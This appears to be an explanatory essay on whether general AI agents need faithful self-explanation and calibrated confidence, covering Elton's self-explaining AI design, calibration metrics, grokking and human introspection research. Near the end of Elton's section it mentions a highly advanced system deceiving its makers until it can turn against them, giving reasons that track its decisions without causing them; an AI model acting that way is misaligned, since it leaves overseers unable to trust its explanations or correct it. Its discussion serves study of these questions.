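# Self-explanation and calibrated confidence in explanations as a requirement for general AI agents

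## What does it mean for an AI system to explain itself?

A self-explanation is an account that an AI system gives of why it produced a certain output. For example, a loan program might reject an applicant and state that the income was too low, or a chatbot might give its reasons when a user asks for them. Researchers were already working on self-explanation in the 1980s with expert systems, which applied rules supplied by human specialists. Interest returned with neural networks, whose workings are hard to understand by inspecting them. Some researchers now hold that a generally intelligent system, able to take on an open-ended range of tasks, must be able to predict its own outputs, explain them, and say how likely each explanation is to be right. "Explanation" and "confidence" each have several meanings, which need to be distinguished to judge that view.

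In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave language models short patient descriptions and asked whether each patient had heart disease. One describes a man between 40 and 50 with chest pain of a kind that doctors do not usually link to the heart, a flat ST segment (a stretch of the heart's electrical trace), and normal blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar. Suppose the model answers "no" and explains that the normal readings outweigh the pain. If the answer changes to "yes" when the man is twenty years older and everything else is the same, then age affected the answer and the explanation left it out. An input altered to test whether the output changes is called a counterfactual.

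### How the answer and the explanation come about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), the model turns each token of the patient description into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. At every layer, the numbers for one token take in information from the tokens before it, so those for "flat ST segment" can reflect the chest pain mentioned earlier. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations. The model uses the last activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process produces "No" and then each word of the explanation.

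No programmer writes the rules that lead from chest pain to "no". Pre-training adjusts the network's internal parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of training a general model further on radiological images. Developers also commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Anthropic, which builds such models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the resulting strategies "arrive inscrutable to us". *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) adds that nobody checks a model's internal states during fine-tuning and feedback, and that nobody has the access to do so. The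 second claim is too strong, since researchers can record activations and partly decode them, but the people who rate answers see only text.

When the user asks the heart-disease model why it answered "no", generating the explanation is "simply another execution of the language model" (Sarkar, 2024, *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*). The same network predicts one token after another, now with a request for reasons in its input, and no separate routine looks up what happened during the first answer. Sarkar concludes that these texts only have the form of explanations and proposes calling them "exoplanations", because they stand outside the process they describe.

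This argument depends on the model having no access to information about its earlier computation while it writes its explanation, and the architecture does not settle whether that is so. Each new token draws on numbers that the network computed for earlier tokens, so traces of the computation behind "no" may still be available. Whether models use them is a question for experiments. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations helped observers predict the models' behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. That is evidence against the most literal reading of Sarkar's title, though many of the explanations could still be bad.

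A model can also write its reasoning before the answer, which is called a chain of thought. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) classes this as a form of self-explanation, along with lists of the input words that mattered most and statements of what would have changed the answer. Unlike an explanation written afterward, a chain of thought can influence the answer, because it is part of the input from which the model computes the answer. But it may leave out other things that influenced the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the behavior being studied, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that it changes how accurately models predict.

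### Three things that go by the name of explanation

*Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of explanation, all of which could be given for the heart-disease model. An input-output explanation reproduces the model's answers with a rule that people can follow, such as "yes for patients over 55 with a flat ST segment". The rule may match nearly every answer without resembling anything inside the network. A mechanistic explanation describes, at least approximately, the steps by which the network turns the patient description into an answer. A meta-level explanation, as Elton calls it, explains the model by its training data, architecture, learning procedure and objective, much as a biologist explains an animal's behaviour by its evolution. An example is "It leans towards yes for older men because most of the sick patients in its training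 records were older men".

The difference between an input-output and a mechanistic account matters because equally good models can work differently. Elton cites networks for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans that were equally accurate, but whose visualised interpretations differed when only the random starting values had changed. Elton's own group trained a network to find the L1 vertebra in CT scans. A radiologist looks down the spine for the last vertebra with ribs and takes the next one. The network was brittle, and Elton suspects that it did something more like looking for a bright object just above the kidneys. Both methods succeed on an ordinary scan, so an input-output account checked only on ordinary scans would not show which one the network used.

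Elton infers that only mechanistic explanations help with worries about robustness and trust. This is slightly too strong, since an input-output account that also held for unusual patients would answer much of the worry. It is also more than people ask of each other. Sarkar notes that human explanations of behaviour rarely mention neurons and mostly work anyway. "His age tipped it" falls between an input-output account and a mechanistic one, because it names a cause but doesn't say how the cause worked.

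### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the output, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) complains that many authors conflated the two, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate a plausible but unfaithful explanation with an imaginary model that predicts epilepsy. The model's explanation cites white blood cell counts and serotonin levels, but the model actually relied on the number of days since the last visit or the weekday of the appointment. Because the explanation sounds medically reasonable, the physician has no reason to look further. In their opposite example, a student asks for the value of 5!. The model may have memorised the result or reached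 it by a route unlike any that humans use. A faithful account of that would be useless to the student, who needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. Which property matters therefore depends on the purpose. A doctor deciding whether to rely on the heart-disease model needs a faithful explanation, but a medical student learning to read the same patient file may be better off with a plausible one.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that training favors coherent explanations over faithful ones. Models learn from human writing, and then from human raters who reward what reads as coherent. A rater who sees "the normal readings outweigh the pain" can judge whether this is sound cardiology but cannot see whether it describes what the network did. An explanation could therefore be rated highly and still be entirely unfaithful.

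Both properties are distinct from the correctness of the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a wrong prediction can come with a faithful explanation. If a model wrongly clears a sick 35-year-old patient because he is young and says so, its explanation is faithful. It is also very useful, because a cardiologist can see at once what went wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence raises a similar problem of two properties that are easy to confuse. Take a model that gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 turn out to be right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it formally as

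$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence. In words: of all the answers given at 80%, 80% are right.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) imagines a place where it rains every second day and a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain each morning. The forecasts are calibrated but don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to predictions that turn out right than to those that turn out wrong. A heart-disease model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence for every patient has the same defect, because the doctor can't use its confidence to tell which patients to examine again.

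Two scores are in common use. Expected calibration error sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

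$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Here are four imaginary models that each answer 70 of 100 heart-disease cases correctly.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
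|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every case | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on every case | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 60 cases (54 right), 40% on 40 cases (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 99% on the same 60 cases, 89% on the same 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

Expected calibration error gives the second and third models the same perfect score, although only the third would help a doctor. AUROC gives the third and fourth the same score because it depends only on the ranking. The Brier score separates the third model from all the others because it includes both calibration and discrimination. It equals a calibration term (reliability) minus a discrimination term (resolution), plus a constant that reflects how mixed the outcomes are, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment in which people judged images of blood cells, gives an extreme example of calibration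 without discrimination. Half the images showed the cell type in question, so a participant who answered 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated but have a resolution of zero.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) caution in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the value of the expected calibration error depends on how one draws the bins. They also note that "the model's confidence" can mean the probability that the network assigns to the token "no", a statement such as "I am 80% sure", or hedging in the text, and that one of these can be well calibrated while another is not. They found no calibration figures in developers' public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

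Calculating any of these scores requires knowing whether each item was correct. For answers this is often easy, since further tests can settle whether the patient has heart disease. Explanation confidence, the probability that a system gives to its explanation being correct, could be poorly calibrated even if the system's confidence in its answers is well calibrated. It is also harder to score, because examining the patient can't show whether age drove the model's answer. Scoring it requires a test of faithfulness, such as whether the explanation helps an observer predict what the model does next.

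### Knowing one's own states

Much of this falls under what psychologists call metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of monitoring and control. In the medical case, monitoring would be noticing that the file has too little information for a safe answer, and control would be asking for an exercise test before answering.

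Monitoring does not require privileged access, which is a way of knowing one's own states that an outside observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives hunger as an example. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while others have to judge from your face or words. The paper sets a strict standard for language models. An observer with only the input and output texts must be unable to recover the information reliably, while the model can recover it because its internal states encode it.

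Researchers disagree about what a self-report must satisfy to count as introspection. An earlier, lightweight definition requires only that the report be accurate and that the state it describes be among its causes. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects that this definition would count the following case as introspection. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake, and they correctly report a fever. The paper instead requires that the process behind the report be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. This definition is more useful to anyone who hopes to learn something from a model that they could not learn from an outside evaluator.

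A self-report is grounded if the process it describes caused the report. A faithful explanation can still be ungrounded. Suppose age did drive the model's "no", but the model cites age only because medical textbooks link age to heart disease. A doctor who had never seen the model could have given the same explanation. It is faithful only by luck, so the model's explanation for the next patient may be wrong.

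### The claim in full

The claim about general AI agents, systems that pursue goals through many steps of their own, asks for four abilities:

1. Predicting one's own outputs, for example whether the answer would change if the patient were twenty years older.
2. Attaching a calibrated and discriminating confidence to those outputs.
3. Explaining them faithfully.
4. Attaching such a confidence to the explanation as well, which Elton asks for explicitly.

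A system can have some of these without the others. The forecaster in the rainy country has half of the second and nothing else.

Self-explanation may be a requirement for trust or for capability. If trust requires it, a doctor would have no good grounds for acting on a model's answer without an explanation, however often the model was right. If capability requires it, a system without it could not do the full range of tasks that general intelligence implies, whether or not anyone trusted it. Liu and colleagues give reasons of both sorts. Monitoring can improve performance by helping a model choose strategies and ask for help when it needs it, and an honest "I don't know" can guide reliance by sending an unclear case to a clinician. These are benefits, but they don't show that self-explanation is required. Trust needs an explanation that somebody else can understand and check, while capability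 might need only an internal signal that steers the system away from its own mistakes, even if the system never put it into words.

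## What would a self-explaining system have to produce?

Daniel Elton, of the US National Institutes of Health, proposed a design for self-explaining AI at a 2020 conference on artificial general intelligence. The system gives a decision and an explanation, with a confidence for each. It also measures how closely the explanation is related to the decision, and warns the user when an input is outside the range it can handle. For a CT scan of a lung nodule, a small lump that may be cancer, the output might be "malignant, 85% sure; because the edge is spiky, 70% sure", with a relatedness score and no warning.

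Elton offers this as an alternative to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's approach. She wants people to use models simple enough to understand, and she considers the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Elton replies that deep neural networks perform best in many fields, and that even heavily compressed image classifiers need at least 100,000 parameters. People trust each other without inspecting each other's brains, but they need to believe that the other person isn't lying and that the reasons given match the process behind the decision. Elton wants to recreate those conditions for machines.

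### Earlier self-explaining systems

An expert system of the 1980s could explain a conclusion by listing the rules it had applied, because the program consisted of such rules. A neural network has no list to print. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, built something similar into the network itself. In its simplest form, their model computes

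$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the degree to which concept $i$ is present in the input $x$, and $\theta_i(x)$ is the weight of that concept for this input. The explanation is the list of concepts and weights. One network for handwritten digits learned a concept that seemed to stand for diagonal strokes. If that concept is present to degree 0.9 and has weight 2, it adds 1.8 to the score for "7".

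A separate neural network produces the weights, so they could differ sharply between two nearly identical images, and the explanations would then mean little. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore penalise such jumps during training. On the digits, accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one. To test faithfulness, they set a concept's weight to zero, record how far the probability of the answer falls, and compare that fall with the original weight. The explanations can also expose mistakes. When a network for photographs misclassified a deer as a ship, its explanation highlighted the blue background.

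However, the explanation doesn't cover where the weights come from. Explaining why diagonal strokes got a weight of 2 would require explaining another deep network. The method also works only for networks with this structure, whereas Elton wanted one for "networks and agents of arbitrary complexity". He added the confidence in the explanation, the warning, and a check that anyone could apply to a finished network.

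### The lung-nodule networks

Elton's main example is a pair of networks that diagnose lung nodules and also score visual attributes radiologists use, such as how sharp the margin is. He describes each network as splitting near its base into a diagnosis branch and an attribute branch, and says nobody has shown that the attribute scores are related to the diagnosis.

That understates the value of both networks. *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes a network whose attribute branches feed into the diagnosis. Removing them lowered the AUROC for malignancy from 0.856 to 0.847, a small but statistically significant drop. But the diagnosis also uses the general image features directly, so it can bypass the attributes. The network correctly classified one nodule as benign despite getting four of its five attributes wrong,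 and wrongly classified another as malignant despite getting all five right. Its scores for roundness were barely better than chance. Elton's worry therefore still holds in a weaker form, because although the attributes help on average, a doctor can't tell whether they explain a particular diagnosis.

*Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses* (LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci, 2019) removed the bypass, at least in the revised version of June 2020. Its network computes the diagnosis solely from six vectors of 16 numbers, one per attribute, and the weights show how much each vector contributed. The network reached 86.4% accuracy on malignancy, against 84.2% for Shen's. But the vector for "margin" could still carry information about something else, because the attribute score is only the vector's length, while the diagnosis uses all 16 numbers.

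### Why a relatedness score can mislead

To check whether an attribute is related to a diagnosis, Elton uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Unlike ordinary correlation, it also picks up relationships that don't follow a straight line:

$$\mathrm{MI}(X,Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

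Here $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If $X$ is a fair coin and $Y$ is a copy of it, the pair also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Elton's paper prints the last expression with its signs reversed, which would give −1.

The score for an attribute $A_j$ looks at the layer where the two branches separate. For each unit $L_i$ in that layer, it multiplies the unit's mutual information with the diagnosis $D$ by its mutual information with the attribute, and adds up the results:

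$$R(A_j) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{MI}(L_i, D)\,\mathrm{MI}(L_i, A_j)$$

In a hypothetical layer with only two units, one is on when the nodule is large and the other when its edge is spiky. In the hospital's data, half the nodules are large, every large nodule is spiky and every small one is smooth, so the two units always have the same value. The diagnosis depends only on the size unit, and the attribute score only on the spikes unit. All four mutual informations are 1 bit, so R = 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. Deleting the spikes unit would leave every diagnosis unchanged, even though this R looks like good support for "malignant because spiky". The system would diagnose a small, spiky nodule as benign while giving it a high score for spikes.

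The score can also miss a real cause. Suppose size and spikes are independent, and the network treats spikes as a sign of cancer in large nodules and against it in small ones. Then neither unit alone gives any information about the diagnosis, so R is 0, even though switching the spikes unit would reverse every diagnosis.

| What the diagnosis depends on | Size and spikes in the data | R for spikes | Effect of switching the spikes unit |
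|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes unit | Always together | 2 | Diagnosis always changes |
| Size unit | Always together | 2 | Diagnosis never changes |
| Both units in combination | Independent | 0 | Diagnosis always changes |

The networks in the top two rows produce exactly the same data, so more scans from the same hospital would not distinguish them. To tell them apart, someone has to intervene by changing one unit while holding the other fixed, and see whether the diagnosis changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's test intervenes by setting a weight to zero. If the size unit and the spikes unit can substitute for each other, deleting either one alone leaves the diagnosis unchanged, and the experimenter has to remove both.

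Elton warns in a footnote that the score does not measure the flow of information through the network. He also suggests training a second model to predict the diagnosis from the attributes. If the second model does worse than the original network, the network must be using something besides the attributes. That inference is sound, but equal accuracy wouldn't show that the network uses only the attributes, since the second model would be perfectly accurate in the hospital above. Elton's idea of an AI that probes how its own outputs depend on its inputs is closer to what the problem needs. Such a system could smooth the nodule's edge in the image and check whether the diagnosis changed.

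### Warning about unfamiliar inputs

A model's applicability domain, a term from the modelling of molecules, is the range of inputs for which it predicts well. Elton writes that a simple way to draw the boundary is to use the convex hull of the training examples, which in two dimensions is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. The system treats each scan as a point whose coordinates are the network's activations, and raises an alert if a new point falls on or outside the hull.

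With realistic numbers of dimensions, the alert would go off for almost every input. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested a network that represents each image by 512 numbers. When they used only 10 of these numbers, picked at random, 90% of ordinary ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers, 26% did, and with 30, 1% did. They also cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of examples exceeds roughly $2^{d/2}/d$. For 512 dimensions, that is more than $10^{74}$ examples.

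This difficulty was already known when Elton wrote. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary, so new points fall outside the hull even when their source has not changed. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull "ultimately useless" once there are more dimensions than examples. One version of Elton's paper suggests reducing the number of dimensions first, but this can destroy the information that the alert needs. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to reduce the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions. Each corner of the cube lies outside the hull of the others, but in the two-dimensional pictures many seemed to lie among the rest.

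A less strict boundary can fail in the opposite way, by not flagging an unfamiliar input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. A standard measure of distance from the training examples separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network had not needed to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so it represented the two similarly. In the same way, a network that has learned only to separate benign from malignant nodules could fail to distinguish an unfamiliar infection from a tumour.

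### Confidence in the decision and in the explanation

Elton recommends Bayesian neural networks for both confidences. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the parameter values that fit the training data, rather than a single value for each parameter, and it averages over that distribution to make a prediction. If different plausible values lead to different diagnoses, confidence is low. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units while the network runs, approximates this with less computation. If 60 of 100 runs give "malignant" and 40 give "benign", the doctor knows that the diagnosis is uncertain.

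Li and colleagues found that Bayesian methods and ensembles, which combine several networks, still measure uncertainty about which known label fits, so neither would warn that no known label fits. If a network has no label for dogs, every plausible version of it may agree that a dog is a cat.

LaLonde and colleagues based their network's confidence on radiologists' ratings. At least three radiologists had rated each nodule, and the network learned to reproduce the spread of their ratings as well as the average. Training penalized confident outputs where the radiologists disagreed. The resulting confidence measure is useful to a doctor, but it concerns the nodule and not the network's reasons for the diagnosis.

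Dropout could show that the score for spikes stays high in 95 of 100 runs. In the hospital where the diagnosis depends only on size, that score would be stable and the nodule would be spiky, but the explanation "because it is spiky" would be false. Elton does not say how to score confidence in an explanation.

### Do neural networks only interpolate?

Elton's whole design rests on the claim that neural networks fill in smoothly between their training examples and do not extract general rules. If so, no short set of rules could describe the mechanism, and networks would fail on inputs unlike their training data, which is why he wants the warning. He draws on *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020), which compares learning to evolution, a blind process of fitting. Someone who knows that some data follow a parabola can predict points far beyond them. A flexible network without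 the rule does well only within the range of the data, but with enough data that range covers almost every input it will receive. The paper's example is a face-recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people. It handles new faces very well, but would do worse on East Asian faces if all its training images showed Western ones.

"Interpolation" has two easily confused meanings here: fitting every training example exactly, and making predictions only inside the convex hull of the training examples. Elton infers from the exact fit that networks cannot extrapolate, but Balestriero and colleagues' results show that image classifiers work outside the hull nearly all the time and still perform well. Hasson and colleagues can accept this because their "interpolation zone" depends on how dense and varied the examples are. But nobody can say precisely where that zone ends, and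 a warning system needs that boundary to work.

The claim that networks don't extract rules has fared worse. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. It saw 30% of all pairs and at first merely memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other 70% rose to nearly 100%. They found that the network had learned to turn each number into a rotation around a circle and to add by combining rotations. It scores each candidate answer $c$ for the sum of $a$ and $b$ approximately as

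$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Every cosine reaches its maximum when $c$ is the right answer, while for wrong answers the cosines partly cancel. The network used five frequencies $k$. Removing those five reduced its performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it. This intervention, of a kind that Elton's score lacks, shows that the network used the rule.

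Multiplication looked more like the mess that Elton expected, because earlier researchers had found that networks trained on it seemed to use all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that these researchers had listed the numbers in the wrong order. Each number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 on the 113-hour clock, so one can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which is 17 on the clock. Nguyen's network answered every unseen pair correctly. When Nguyen ordered the numbers by exponent, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of 512 neurons responded mainly to a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. A network can therefore look uninterpretable because the analyst has used the wrong method.

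These networks are tiny, though, their tasks each consist of one exact rule, and the unseen pairs came from the same table as the training pairs. They are counterexamples to the claim that networks never extract rules, but a network for lung scans may still work mostly by fitting. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* defends direct fitting as a workable way to learn to see. Language models that have since proved long-open theorems are harder to explain as direct fitting. Elton's point that equally accurate models can work differently has held up better. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same sum.

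Under the weaker premise that researchers can sometimes recover a network's actual mechanism, they can check the network's explanations against it. Self-explanation, Elton's "alternative to interpretable AI", then depends on interpretability research, since even his relatedness score requires access to the network's internal units.

Elton argues for the design on grounds of trust. He writes that we wouldn't trust a doctor who could not say how sure a diagnosis was, and that AI should meet the same standard. He does not argue that a system unable to explain itself would be less capable. He proposes his methods for present-day networks and leaves open whether they would work for general AI, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concern that a highly advanced system might deceive its makers until it could turn against them. The relatedness score would offer little protection against such a system,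 because it could give reasons that closely track its decisions but play no part in them.

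## Why would general intelligence need self-explanation?

Elton wants AI systems to explain themselves so that people can trust them. Other researchers make a stronger claim, that a system without self-knowledge would not be generally intelligent, whether or not anyone trusted it. They argue from the definition of general intelligence, from human psychology, from the way people handle hard decisions, and from a mathematical theory of self-reference. Most of their arguments support some kind of self-monitoring, but the further step to self-explanation is usually weak.

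### The argument from definition

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain and can do practically any job that would otherwise need a human mind. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin added self-knowledge to the definition in their 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*. Their AGI has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solves many kinds of problems, and learns to solve new ones.

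By that definition, general intelligence includes self-understanding. If a system that cannot explain its decisions does not understand itself, then it is not generally intelligent. But that premise is doubtful. A heart-disease model could know that it does badly on patients under 30 and that it tends to give chest pain too much weight. It would then understand itself reasonably well, even if it could not explain why it answered "no" for one particular man.

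Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) go much further in *Thinking Beyond Tokens*. They count reflective self-awareness among the "core attributes of general intelligence", write that models such as GPT-4 lack it, and conclude that making models larger will not lead to AGI. But they define AGI as broad, human-level reasoning and learning that needs no retraining for each task, and this definition does not include self-awareness. They would therefore have to show that a system without self-awareness must fail at some of this reasoning or learning, but they mostly assert it.

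Other definitions leave self-knowledge out. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, measured by ten equally weighted abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed (Reynolds, 2025, *From Checklists to Clusters*). GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and both got zero for storing long-term memories. None of the ten is metacognition, though some tests may reward it indirectly, for instance if they penalise a system for inventing a memory instead of admitting that it has none. A system could therefore in principle score 100%, and so count as an AGI, without explaining any of its answers.

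This doesn't refute Goertzel and Pennachin, since people can define a term as they like. The psychometric definition also excludes autonomous agency, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. That gap matters here because the claim about self-explanation concerns agents.

Reynolds's objection to the equal weights offers a way to resolve the dispute over words. Under those weights, a system that remembers nothing from one session to the next would lose only ten points. He doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent, given what it could not do. We can apply the same test to self-explanation by asking which tasks a system would fail at if it couldn't explain itself.

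### The argument from human cognition

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw on what psychologists and neuroscientists know about people to divide general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and movement, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition.

1. People can handle a wide range of tasks because they have these ten faculties.
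2. A system that is much weaker than people in any of the ten will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.
3. A generally intelligent system does not fail at such tasks.
4. So a generally intelligent system needs metacognition, at about the human level.

They call the importance of the ten faculties a hypothesis, expect that some parts of human cognition may not matter for AI, and write that experiments still have to connect each faculty with real-world performance. Such experiments have been hard to run for metacognition because good tests were missing. In a blog post on the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) named metacognition as one of the five abilities with the largest evaluation gaps and announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for designing new evaluations.

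The framework splits metacognition into ten smaller abilities. The examples on the right apply them to the heart-disease model.

| Group | Ability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Limitations | It knows that it does badly on patients under 30 |
| Knowledge | Learning processes | It knows that more examples of a rare condition would help |
| Knowledge | Metamemory | It knows whether it has any information about a certain drug |
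| Knowledge | Behavioural patterns | It knows that it leans towards "yes" for older men |
| Monitoring | Confidence calibration | It is right in 80% of the cases where it is 80% sure |
| Monitoring | Judgments of learning | It can tell whether the last 20 examples improved its reading of heart traces |
| Monitoring | Error monitoring | It notices that it has misread a blood pressure |
| Monitoring | Source judgments | It can tell whether a cholesterol value came from the file or from its own guess |
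| Control | Error correction | It goes back and changes the diagnosis |
| Control | Choice of learning strategy | It stops studying easy cases and turns to hard ones |

The list includes calibrated confidence in answers and actions. Knowledge of behavioural patterns covers part of self-prediction, since a model can use knowledge of its lean towards "yes" for older men to guess its answer about a particular older man. But the list doesn't include a faithful account of why the system gave a particular output, or confidence in such an account. Source judgments come closest, but they concern where a piece of information came from, not whether it affected the answer.

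The omission fits the framework's method, because Burnell and colleagues test what a system can do and deliberately leave open how it does it. A faithful explanation has to correctly describe how the system does what it does. The researchers also remark that metacognitive knowledge might be a special case of knowledge about the world. The model could learn that it leans towards "yes" by reading a published evaluation of itself, without privileged access. So even if the DeepMind argument is right, a system could meet all its requirements and still be unable to explain itself.

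### People are intelligent and often wrong about their reasons

If human intelligence is the model, it matters how well people explain themselves. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the classic evidence that people often do it badly in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

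In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and later answered seemingly unrelated questions. Some learned the pair "ocean–moon" and were later asked to name a detergent, for which the related answer was "Tide". Pairs like this raised the frequency of the related answer from 10% to 20%. Students who said "Tide" explained that it was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

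A study that Nisbett published with Nancy Bellows the same year bears on privileged access. Participants rated a job applicant after reading her application, in which the experimenters varied details such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The participants then said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who hadn't read the application, guessed how much such details would affect someone. For most of the ratings, the participants' reports agreed closely with these guesses and hardly at all with the real effects. The participants seem to have applied a common theory of what sways people, which an outsider could apply equally well. Nisbett and Wilson accept that such reports are often correct, because the common theory often is. When the reports are correct, they are faithful but ungrounded, like the heart-disease model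 that cites age because textbooks do.

The shoppers were generally intelligent, which is strong evidence that general intelligence doesn't require a faithful explanation of every decision. It is weaker evidence against less demanding versions of the claim, because Nisbett and Wilson mostly studied quick judgments that the experimenter had influenced in ways nobody would suspect. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980, in *Verbal Reports as Data*, that people can report accurately on what they are attending to while they work through a problem. An engineer who is wrong about why she likes a brand of pen may still be right about why she made a beam thicker. Perhaps general intelligence does require faithful explanations of deliberate steps like this in long pieces of work.

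People also overestimate how well they understand how things work, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). In their experiments, participants rated how well they understood things like zippers, flush toilets and helicopters on a scale from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of them work and rated themselves again. They gave another rating after answering a question that required understanding, such as how to pick a lock, and a final one after reading an expert's explanation. Their ratings dropped once they had tried to explain. The ratings dropped much less or not at all for capital cities, film plots and procedures such as baking cookies.

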